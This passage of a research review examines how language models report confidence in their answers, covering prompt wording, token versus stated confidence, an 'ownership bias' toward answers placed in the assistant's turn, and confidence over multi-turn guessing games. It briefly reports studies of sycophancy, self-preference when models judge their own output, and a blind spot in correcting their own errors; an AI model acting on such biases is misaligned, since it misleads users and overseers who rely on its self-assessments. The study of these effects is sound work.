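Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested a wider range of wordings on 11 models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4o. A model first answered a short factual question, and a second prompt then requested its confidence in that answer. They wrote seven versions of the second prompt:

- the "probability" that the answer is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0
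- the "probability", from 0% to 100%
- the "probability", from 0 to 10
- the "confidence" that the answer is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0
- the "certainty" that the answer is correct, from 0 to 10
- one of 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain"
- the same 13 phrases as lettered options.

They rescaled all the responses to run from 0 to 1 and calculated a measure they call robustness. For each question $i$ of $N$, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the confidences that different prompts produced for the same answer:

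$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Across the seven confidence prompts, the robustness of stated confidence was 0.913, which means that confidence in the same answer typically varied by about 9 percentage points. A separate test kept the confidence prompt the same but used ten versions of the first prompt, which requests the answer, and robustness was 0.986. That result provides little evidence about the effect of wording the confidence question differently, because the model usually gave the same answer and so was responding to almost identical text each time it stated its confidence.

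Some of the 9 points come from converting phrases into numbers. The researchers scored "Almost Certain" as 0.95 and "Likely" as 0.7, based on earlier work on how people understand them. A model that states 1.0 on one prompt and chooses "Almost Certain" on another therefore appears 5 points less confident on the second.

The key word in a prompt, such as "probability" or "confidence", seems to matter less than whether the model answers in numbers or phrases. Confidences correlated more strongly between numerical prompts with different scales and key words than between numerical prompts and those asking for phrases. Models of up to 32 billion parameters were the least consistent, especially when the phrases were lettered. Only the comparison of "probability" with "confidence" isolates the key word, since the "certainty" prompt also changes the scale. In *Look It Up* (2025), the confidences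 that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under two wordings of the request were also closely correlated, at 0.84 to 0.88.

Verbal confidence categories are miscalibrated, but the error is easy to correct. In the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, four models chose a confidence class, and the researchers read each class as the midpoint of its range. This gave an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.27. The researchers then applied isotonic recalibration, which uses past accuracy to assign new numbers to the classes while preserving their order, and the ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The error was in the numbers they had first assigned to the classes. Someone who reads "Highly likely" as 90% could make the same mistake, and can correct it by checking how often answers with that label are right.

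### A steady signal can still be uninformative

Xia and colleagues also compared ten ways of estimating confidence. Besides calibration, discrimination and robustness, they measured sensitivity, which is how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of factual questions. Two of the methods shown are small predictors that the researchers trained on a model's internal activations, using 2,000 example questions per dataset.

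| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Token confidence | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Predictor that uses the question only | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Predictor that uses the question and the answer | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The robustness column measures how little a confidence score changes across the ten wordings of the answer prompt. Stated confidence does well on average because it hardly changes even when the answer does, but it can still vary widely on a single question. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

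No method won on every measure. The question-only predictor came first when the researchers combined each method's ranks across the measures, though it ranked low on robustness and sensitivity. Its score can indicate that a question is hard, but it is the same for every answer to that question, so it cannot help choose between two answers. The comparison also favours this predictor over stated confidence, token confidence and P(True), because those methods use no training examples.

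### Asking for the answer and the confidence together or apart

Xia and colleagues asked for the model's confidence in a separate prompt, but many researchers ask for it along with the answer. The two methods are hard to compare because asking for confidence can change the answer.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice knowledge questions in African languages, using one prompt for stated confidence and another for token confidence. The two prompts led to the same choice on 73% of the questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence. The difference remained on questions where both prompts led to the same choice, so changed answers don't fully explain it. In English, stated and token confidence were about equally well calibrated.

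In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted five open models of seven to nine billion parameters for a short guess alone and, separately, for a guess and its probability. The wording of the guess differed between the two prompts on 59.5% of the questions.

### The same answer, read after different text

Kim and Kang's main experiment avoids such changes. They took each model's answer and stated confidence from a single response to a prompt by Tian and colleagues, in which the answer follows the word "Guess:". They held both fixed, along with the judgement of whether the answer was right, then placed the answer after different text and recalculated its length-adjusted token confidence. They did this for five models on four datasets, giving 20 combinations.

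| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt without its request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| The full original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 throughout, which was higher than that of token confidence in the first row and lower in the others. Most of the change came from the instruction to be brief, probably because a chat model often answers a plain question with a full sentence, which leaves little probability for the bare answer. Telling the model to give only the answer removes most of the alternative wordings. Asking for a probability raised token confidence further but hardly affected the ranking of answers.

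To compare the two signals, Kim and Kang subtracted one ECE from the other:

$$g = \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{stated}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{token}}$$

The gap $g$ is positive when token confidence is the better calibrated signal. Its average size was 0.304 when token confidence was read after the plain question. Reading token confidence after the full original prompt instead shifted the gap by 0.287 on average, which is nearly as large as the gap itself. The shift changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all 8 the 95% intervals excluded zero both before and after the change. For AUROC, the average gap was 0.145 and the average shift was 0.189. Which signal had the better AUROC changed clearly in 8 combinations and by narrower margins in 5 more.

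Whether the full prompt raises or lowers ECE depends on how often the model is right. Suppose every answer has the average token confidence, 0.149 after the plain question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The full prompt then raises ECE from 0.15 to 0.43 if 30% of the answers are right, but lowers it from 0.65 to 0.07 if 80% are right. In the actual data, the full prompt gave better-calibrated token confidence in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the average of $g$ across the 20 combinations barely moved, from 0.124 to 0.126.

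### Why this undermines general claims about the better signal

Both measurements used the same models, answers and stated confidences. In the 8 combinations that changed, the better-calibrated signal switched between stated confidence and token confidence only because the researchers calculated the answer's probability after different text. Published comparisons also differ in the text they use, and Kim and Kang point out that some don't report it. The result also depends on accuracy, so it can change with harder questions even if the prompt stays the same. A finding that one signal is better calibrated therefore applies only to the prompt and questions tested.

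The headline figures come from an extreme comparison, because few people would judge a short answer by its probability after a question that never requested a short answer. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead, moving to the full prompt shifted the gap by only 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and the better signal did not clearly change in any combination. When the answer was a single letter from a list of options, the signal with the better AUROC never changed. The problem is therefore most serious for free-text answers and loosely specified prompts. It does not appear to go away in larger models, at least up to 72 billion parameters, since the shift in four larger models was at least as big as in the original five.

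The rule for marking answers also matters, but again mostly with the plain question. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181 with the plain question and by only 0.005 with the full prompt. Using a different formula for calibration error changed the gap by no more than 0.027 on average.

Anyone who uses token confidence to decide which answers to accept should calculate it in the same prompt that produced the answer. A threshold of 0.5 would reject most answers with one prompt text, where confidence averaged 0.149, and accept most with the other, where it averaged 0.732. Recalibration fitted with one text did not work for the other.

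Stated confidence also varies with the wording of the answer. Kim and Kang inserted their own answers after "Guess:" and had the models supply only the probability. On trivia questions, two correct forms of the same answer differed by 0.114 in average stated confidence. The models gave higher confidence to the form they usually wrote themselves, so familiarity may explain the difference. Across all the datasets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of the pairs the two received the same number. The wording of a correct answer can therefore affect stated confidence more than whether the answer is correct.

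### How the question presents its information

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) kept the question the same but varied how it presented a piece of evidence. Each item had a description of an everyday scene, a statement about it, and an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In separate calls, a model gave the probability of the statement with and without the extra sentence. Jhang introduced the extra sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

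The main measure is how far the probability moves in the right direction, averaged over the two kinds of sentence. The starting probability cancels out:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{supporting}} - p_{\text{opposing}})$$

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and all of them moved their probabilities in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Introducing the extra sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. It also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often, from 9.2% to 11.7% of updates for GPT-6.1 Sol, so the effect is not only a reasonable discounting of hearsay. In one item about two college football players, the extra sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its probability from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, and raised it to 100% when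 "someone" had said it.

### One estimate or several

Jhang also compared a single probability with the weighted average of five estimates of the same probability, using weights the model gave. The table shows how this affected the movement $s$ and the share of extreme values (5% or lower, or 95% or higher).

| Model | Movement in points, one estimate → five | Extreme values, one estimate → five |
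|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 → 6.3 | 42.0% → 4.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 → 10.7 | 29.6% → 4.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 → 15.3 | 14.4% → 4.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 → 22.8 | 25.2% → 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 → 22.5 | 24.0% → 17.5% |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme values in all 15 configurations. This is useful for tracking evidence, because a model that starts at 100% can't go higher when it receives further support. But asking for five estimates also weakened the response to the evidence, greatly for the two small models at the top of the table and slightly or not at all for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The items have no true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether fewer extreme values made the models better calibrated.

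Averaging causes part of the loss. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved further in the right direction than the weighted average, which moved further than a plain average. For gpt-oss-120b, using the highest-weighted estimate turned a loss of 2.3 points into a gain of 1.7, though a gain that small could be due to chance. Jhang made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

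Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses, each a different possible answer. This improved GPT-4's calibration on science exam questions but, as Jhang notes, worsened it on trivia. Listing different answers makes the model account for the possibility that its first answer is wrong, whereas giving five estimates for one statement only produces a range of numbers, so evidence for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

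### Fixed fields and JSON

Jhang's experiment includes a small test of structured output, with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and 30 pairs of extra sentences. The models' estimates moved less when they gave five weighted estimates instead of one, and removing the weights restored much of the lost movement. For GPT-4o mini, the movement for "learned" and "someone said" added up to 43.2 with one estimate, 26.5 with five weighted estimates and 37.5 with five unweighted ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, the totals were 41.0, 23.9 and 36.5. Adding a weight to each line was enough to weaken the response to the evidence, though the five unweighted estimates were also much closer together.

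In another version, the models had to return the five weighted estimates as JSON, a format of named fields that other software can read, with no other text. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 26.5 to 13.4, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed almost the same, at 23.7. Banning other text also cut the average response from 175 tokens to 61 for GPT-4o mini and from 369 to 80 for GPT-4.1 mini, so the models could no longer reason or draft their numbers first. GPT-4o mini's lower score could therefore come from the JSON, the missing text or both. Every response was readable and nearly all the weights added up to 1, so filling in the form correctly does not guarantee that the numbers respond to the evidence.

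Forms can also distort results when models fill them in incorrectly. Kim and Kang requested confidence on a 0–100 scale and accepted only responses that included the label "Probability:". They could keep 25.9% of the responses from Llama 3 8B and at least 99.1% from each of the other models. If a model omits a field more often for some kinds of question than for others, measuring its calibration on the remaining answers gives a misleading result.

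Dai and Wang, Xia and colleagues, and Kim and Kang all had the model state its confidence after the answer, and they and Jhang put one question in each prompt. Their results for rating scales don't show whether the order of the fields or the number of questions on a form changes confidence. A scale changes which numbers the model can choose, while the order of the fields changes what it has already written when it chooses one. With several questions on one form, each rating could also depend on the answers and ratings above it.

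## Is a model surer of an answer because the answer is its own?

Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer between the user's turn and the assistant's turn to test whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears as its own. They found that it usually is, and they call this effect an "ownership bias".

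### What chat training and the template each add

The researchers first measured how much of a chat model's miscalibration comes from the template. They gave six open models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested three versions of each model: the base model, which had only learned to predict text; the chat-trained model without the template; and the chat-trained model with it. Each question has four options, one of them correct, and the researchers scored the model's confidence in all four. The table shows averages over the six models.

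| Version | Answers right | ECE, token confidence | ECE, P(True) | ECE, percentages | ECE, verbal categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Chat-trained, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Chat-trained, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

For token confidence, chat training added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE) on average, and the template added another 0.027. The relative effects differed between model families. In the two Llama models, the template added about as much error as the training did. The template added 0.049 and training added 0.051 in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.029 and 0.022 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, training accounted for most of the increase.

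### The same answer in two places

The main experiment compares two prompts. In the assistant version, a user message asks the model to answer a multiple-choice question, and an assistant message gives one of the options, say B. A second user message asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct. In the user version, a single user message introduces a multiple-choice question "(with answer)", lists the options, gives B as the answer, and asks how confident the model is that "the answer" is correct.

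The researchers did this for all four options and measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven categories from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1. For percentages and categories, they compared the probabilities of all the permitted responses, corrected for a tendency to favour short ones, and took the most probable, rather than letting the model write freely. The table shows how much higher average confidence was in the assistant version.

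| Test | P(True) | Percentages | Verbal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU without listed options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

On MMLU the difference was statistically significant for every open model and every method, but its size varied widely. Qwen3 30B's confidence expressed in verbal categories rose by 0.461, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose by 0.025. P(True) changed the least of any method on MMLU but the most on arithmetic. Correcting a model's confidence in its own answers would therefore mean subtracting a different amount for each model, method and task.

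The multiple-choice format also makes the error detectable without knowing which answers are right. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. In the assistant version they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, and in the user version to between 135% and 243%. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% per option, when the average should be 25%. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the totals, but they were still above 100%.

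### Does the model treat the answer as its own?

The models had not chosen the answers that appeared as theirs. The researchers inserted each of the four options, so at least three were options the model would not have picked. They varied the conversation turn in which an answer appeared, not who produced it.

They suggest that the model trusts its own generation process, as if reasoning that it would have given another answer had it doubted this one. That inference would be fair for a freely chosen answer, since the options these models ranked highest were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for an option picked at random. But inserting every option as the model's answer makes the inference false by design, so the MMLU figures probably overstate the harm in ordinary use, where a model rates only the answer it gave. The tests without listed options are closer to ordinary use because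 they showed the model a single answer. In those tests, the assistant version still had the worse ECE, by 0.063 to 0.181 on average depending on the task and method.

A model's greater confidence in its own answers might also be justified if it had information about them that an outsider could not get. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little sign of such information. After training on past results, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B predicted about equally well which of Qwen's answers were right, and the same held for Llama's answers.

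G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, separated the assistant's turn from real authorship. They had Llama 3.1 70B read responses to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other models, and placed each response in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any template. At every token they recorded the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

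Here $p_v$ is the probability of each possible next token $v$. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token. The chat-trained model had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text wherever the text appeared, and placing text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further. Llama's base version had almost the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text, and formatting had only a modest effect. The reduction in entropy on a model's own text was absent at about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

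Both placing text in a chat model's own turn and having the model write that text itself can make the model more certain of what comes next. This evidence bears only indirectly on whether a model is surer of its own answers, because certainty about the next word is different from confidence that an answer is true. If the same pattern holds for confidence, then inserting an answer the model didn't write into its turn captures the effect of the turn but misses the effect of real authorship.

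Some models can also detect when text has been inserted into their responses. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers forced a random word into a Claude model's response and then asked the model whether it had meant the word. The models typically answered that they had not. A bare "B" is less conspicuous than a random word, but if a model does recognize that an answer was inserted, it would show a smaller own-answer effect for that answer than for one it actually gave.

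The closest independent test, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), found a similar effect. Ten models rated the same material in a fresh user message and in their own turn. The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced. On multiple-choice questions, models raised their ratings of the option they had selected. Results were mixed for essays that the researchers had inserted. When the essays were presented as its own, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points less harmful on a ten-point scale, while Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points more harmful. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, the same Gemma model had stated percentages 0.321 higher for inserted answers. Harmfulness and correctness are different judgements, but these opposite results are a reason not to assume that the effect of the assistant's turn carries over from quiz questions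 to other work.

### How much the wording explains

Besides placing the answer in different turns, the two prompts differ in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, and the assistant version has an extra turn.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording alone in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in them again, once with a reworded request and once by asking for the probability of being wrong. The scores changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, ignoring direction. Increases and decreases would partly cancel out in an average like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues', so ordinary rewording is too weak to explain average gaps of 0.158 to 0.268, though it could explain the gaps of 0.015 and 0.025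 that Llama 3.1 70B showed for percentages and categories.

The word "your" probably also accounts for only a small part of the effect. Khullar and colleagues kept a piece of insecure code in the user's message and changed only its stated author, attributing it to the model itself, another model, or nobody in particular. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This fits the order of the text, since the markers of the assistant's turn come before the answer and can shape the model's assessment of it, while "your answer" comes too late to do so.

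The phrase "(with answer)" in the user version sounds like an answer key, which should raise the model's confidence and so probably makes the measured difference smaller. Two further prompts would settle most of the question, one asking about "your answer" with the answer in the user's turn and one asking about "the answer" with it in the assistant's turn.

The effect also fits Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence is more closely related to its willingness to stand by an answer than to whether the answer is correct. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the model's later decision to give or withhold the answer accounted for 11% to 48% of the variation in verbal-category confidence, while correctness accounted for no more than 5%. When an answer is in the assistant's turn, the model appears to have already committed to it, and that alone could raise its stated confidence.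 This is a conjecture, because Kumaran did not vary whose answer it was.

### Sycophancy and self-preference

Chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that if sycophancy governed confidence, models would be more confident in answers placed in the user's turn, but they found the reverse. This result is weaker evidence against sycophancy than it seems, because the user in their prompt never claims to believe the answer.

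A fairer comparison would have the user vouch for the answer, but even then a rise in the model's confidence would be ambiguous because, as *BASIL* (2025) argues, a person's belief is itself some evidence about the truth. *BASIL* therefore compares three conditions, in which the model is given no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. Only the difference between the last two measures deference to the user in particular.

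Models often give up their own answer when shown a different one. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model debate a question, showing each copy its own previous answer and one peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers compared how often the model switched to the peer's answer with how often it repeated its own. Because the peer was a copy, neither answer was more reliable on average, yet most models switched more often than they kept their own answer. For Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU, the difference between the two rates was 0.608, and it fell to 0.024 when the researchers removed the labels identifying whose answer was whose. Mistral 7B was an exception on arithmetic, where it mostly kept its own answer.

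This conflicts with a general preference for one's own answers, but not with the narrower finding about confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model one proposed answer and asked how sure it was, whereas Choi and colleagues showed it two and recorded which one it gave next. A model can be too confident in an answer shown alone because the answer seems to be its own, and still abandon it as soon as a peer disagrees.

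Several early studies of models as judges found that they prefer their own outputs to those of other models, which gives the own-answer effect some support. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a weak one should prefer its own output, because that output is better. Models may also favour familiar text, meaning text they find easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were equally easy for the judge to predict and still found self-preference, clearly on programming tasks but barely on health questions. Neither quality nor familiar phrasing can explain Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' result, because their two prompts contain the same answer.

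*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) uses a similar design to study mistakes. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they corrected when the same errors came from an outside source, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5% across models. They also wrote far fewer words that signal a change of course when the error was their own, and inserting a word such as "But" or "However" led them to correct more of their errors. This suggests that part of the own-answer effect may come from a failure to start checking rather than from biased checking.

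### Moving the answer to the user's turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using the effect as a remedy by copying the model's answer into a user message and then asking the model for its confidence. This takes one extra request and needs no retraining or data on past answers. On MMLU, the averages for the six open models improve on every measure.

| Signal | ECE, assistant's turn → user's turn | Brier score, assistant's turn → user's turn |
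|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 → 0.190 | 0.297 → 0.208 |
| Percentages | 0.608 → 0.429 | 0.547 → 0.352 |
| Verbal categories | 0.501 → 0.240 | 0.433 → 0.181 |

For comparison, a model that assigned 25% to every option would have a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Only the verbal categories had a better average score, and the difference was small.

An overseer also needs to know whether the move helps to separate right answers from wrong ones or merely lowers every score. The researchers did not report AUROC, but their other figures allow a partial check. With $p$ for confidence and $y$ for the outcome, the Brier score splits into two parts:

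$$\mathrm{BS} = (\bar{p} - \bar{y})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p - y)$$

Lowering every confidence by the same amount changes only the first part of the Brier score, which can't be larger than the square of the ECE. So a uniform reduction can't bring the score below $\mathrm{BS} - \mathrm{ECE}^2$. For Qwen3 4B's verbal categories, that limit is 0.476 − 0.545², or about 0.18. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the score to 0.06, so the move must have lowered some confidences much more than others.

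By the same calculation, the move beat the limit in six of the 18 combinations of model and method: three with P(True), three with verbal categories and none with percentages. In the other twelve, a uniform reduction could account for the whole improvement. Beating the limit doesn't prove better discrimination, because stretching the scale without reordering the answers could have the same effect. However, the researchers' plots show a group of wrong answers with confidence near zero in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's, which is the kind of change that would improve discrimination. The two best scores, about 0.06 for both Qwen3 models, are surprisingly good for models that choose the right option 73% and 83% of the time, and they need replication.

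More direct evidence comes from code patches that models had written themselves. Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch was in a fresh user message and 0.92 when it was in the model's previous turn. For quiz questions, the case for moving the answer to the user's turn is strongest when confidence is measured with P(True) or verbal categories. When models gave percentages, their confidence was still so inflated with the answer in the user's turn that all six had a worse Brier score than a constant 25% would have had.

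## Does confidence track the evidence as a conversation goes on?

Each message in a conversation adds to the text a model reads before it answers, but some messages, such as a request to elaborate, add no new evidence. If confidence tracks the evidence, it should rise as messages narrow down the answer and stay about the same when they don't. This is simplest to test in conversations where nobody disputes the answer, because an objection puts pressure on the model as well as giving it information.

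### Clues that accumulate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built two guessing games for this purpose in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. One is a version of Twenty Questions, where the thing to guess might be a television and each clue is a yes-or-no question with its answer. The other is a city game with open-ended clues, such as that the city is in Asia, is inland and has a tropical climate.

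The researchers used two language models to produce the dialogues. At each turn, one gave a clue, and the other made a guess and judged whether other answers still fitted. A dialogue ended once the guess was right and the second model saw no alternative. The researchers discarded dialogues that never reached this point, which left 1,848 turns about 226 entities and 1,625 turns about 223 cities. The tested models then read these fixed dialogues and guessed after every clue, so no model could gain an advantage by asking better questions.

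The researchers also used two existing quiz datasets, GRACE and TrickMe, in which each question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones. Each question has a single right answer from the start, and an expert might know it after the first clue. But in the city game, nobody can name the city after learning only that it is in Asia.

The researchers tested four models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). After each guess, they measured the model's stated confidence, P(True) and sampled confidence. The prompts for stated confidence and P(True) called the guess a "proposed answer" without attributing it to the model, which should limit the own-answer effect on those two signals.

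Zhang and colleagues added a fourth signal, P(Sufficient), which is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the clues so far are enough to conclude that the answer is exactly the one proposed. This is a stricter question than whether the guess is right. If the clues leave two equally likely cities, a guess has a 50% chance of being right, but P(Sufficient) should be close to zero because the clues don't settle the answer.

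### Measuring calibration and rising confidence

Zhang and colleagues set two criteria for confidence during a dialogue. Average confidence at each stage should match the share of guesses that are right, and confidence should rise as information accumulates.

For the first criterion they defined InfoECE. Dialogues differ in length, so turn $i$ of a dialogue with $L$ turns counts as stage $i/L$. The researchers sort all turns into $B$ bins by stage and average the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

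$$\mathrm{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

InfoECE compares only average confidence with average accuracy at each stage, so it can miss serious errors. Suppose half the guesses at some stage are right, and a model has 100% confidence in every wrong guess and 0% in every right one. Its average confidence is 50%, the same as its accuracy, so this stage adds nothing to InfoECE. Ordinary ECE, which groups answers by confidence, would be 1, the worst possible value. Grouping a stage's answers by confidence can reveal more error but never less, so InfoECE is only a lower bound on the calibration error. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with ECE@T, which computes ordinary ECE separately at each turn, though it applies the measure to persuasion.

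For the second criterion, Zhang, Yang and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a dialogue. If confidence is higher at the later turn in $N_{\text{up}}$ pairs and lower in $N_{\text{down}}$ pairs, then

$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{up}} - N_{\text{down}}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Confidences of 60%, 70%, 65% and 90% over four turns give five rising pairs and one falling pair, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn, and 0 means no overall trend. Pairs with equal confidence count in the denominator but not the numerator, so they pull τ toward 0. This puts stated confidence at a disadvantage, since models repeat a few round numbers.

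Even a perfect reasoner would not always have a τ of 1. A clue can rule out the most likely answer and leave several weaker candidates, and confidence in the best guess should then fall. On average, confidence should still rise, because the reasoner can either keep the old guess, whose expected probability of being right is unchanged, or switch to a better one.

### Which signals follow the clues

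The table shows InfoECE and then τ for the two larger models, on the city game and on GRACE.

| Signal | Llama 70B, cities | Llama 70B, GRACE | Qwen 72B, cities | Qwen 72B, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.32 / 0.64 |
| Sampled confidence | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
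| P(Sufficient) | 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.84 | 0.33 / 0.66 |

P(Sufficient) was by far the best confidence measure in the city game, where the other measures were much too high. Llama 70B guessed correctly on about 19% of turns there, but its stated confidence averaged about 81%. On the quizzes, P(Sufficient) had little or no advantage. For Llama 8B on GRACE, sampled confidence was better calibrated than P(Sufficient), with an InfoECE of 0.11 against 0.24.

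Difficulty explains part of the contrast between the two tasks, since Llama 70B was right on 48% of GRACE turns. It doesn't confound comparisons between signals on the same task, because all the signals apply to the same guesses.

P(Sufficient) also benefits from the structure of the games. Early on, the clues don't settle the answer and the guess is usually wrong, so a low value is correct both as a judgment of the clues and as a level of confidence in the guess. Neither InfoECE nor τ measures how well a method separates right guesses from wrong ones at a given stage.

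The researchers also measured confidence in the true answer at every turn, whatever the model had guessed. Measured this way, confidence rose more steadily for all the signals. For Qwen 72B's P(Sufficient) on cities, τ was 0.94, compared with 0.84 when measured on the model's own guesses. Some of the unevenness in the table therefore comes from models changing their guesses. An overseer can't use this measure, since it requires knowing the true answer.

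Telling the models to reason before stating their confidence did not consistently help. In the two games, it lowered InfoECE in four of the eight model-game combinations and raised it in the other four. One of the quiz results, an InfoECE of 0.96 for Llama 70B on GRACE, looks like an error. Since 48% of guesses were right overall, such a large gap between confidence and accuracy would require accuracy near 0% or 100% at every stage and confidence at the opposite extreme.

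### An empty turn

Confidence could also rise only because the conversation is getting longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real clue with a placebo that was true of almost anything, such as answering yes to "Are there roads in the city?" They compared confidence before the turn, after the placebo and after the real clue. The table shows Llama 70B's results on the city game.

| Signal | Before | After the placebo | After the real clue |
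|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| P(True) | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Sampled confidence | 52.4% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| P(Sufficient) | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |

Here all four signals distinguished a real clue from a placebo. The distinction was less clear in other combinations. On Twenty Questions, the same model's stated confidence fell slightly after both. Llama 8B's P(True) on cities rose by 11.8 points after the placebo and by only 9.7 after the real clue. Across 40 comparisons, confidence changed by a statistically significant amount in 27 after real clues and in 18 after placebos, so a turn with almost no information still often changed the model's confidence.

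A fall in P(Sufficient) after a placebo, such as the one from 14.3% to 3.0%, is also a mistake, because a useless clue is no evidence against the answer and the earlier clues are still there. Zhang and colleagues count it in the measure's favour that it often falls this way, and a mistake on the side of caution may matter less in practice. P(Sufficient) was also not reliable in every model. Qwen 72B's score on cities fell by 11.8 points after the placebo and by 13.0 after the real clue.

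### The same clues as a dialogue or a summary

The study's most direct test of format gives the model the same clues both as the full dialogue and as a short summary in a single prompt. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average, but confidence often changed a great deal.

| Model, task and signal | Dialogue | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, cities, stated confidence | 80.6% | 87.7% |
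| Llama 8B, cities, stated confidence | 87.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B, cities, P(True) | 80.7% | 51.6% |
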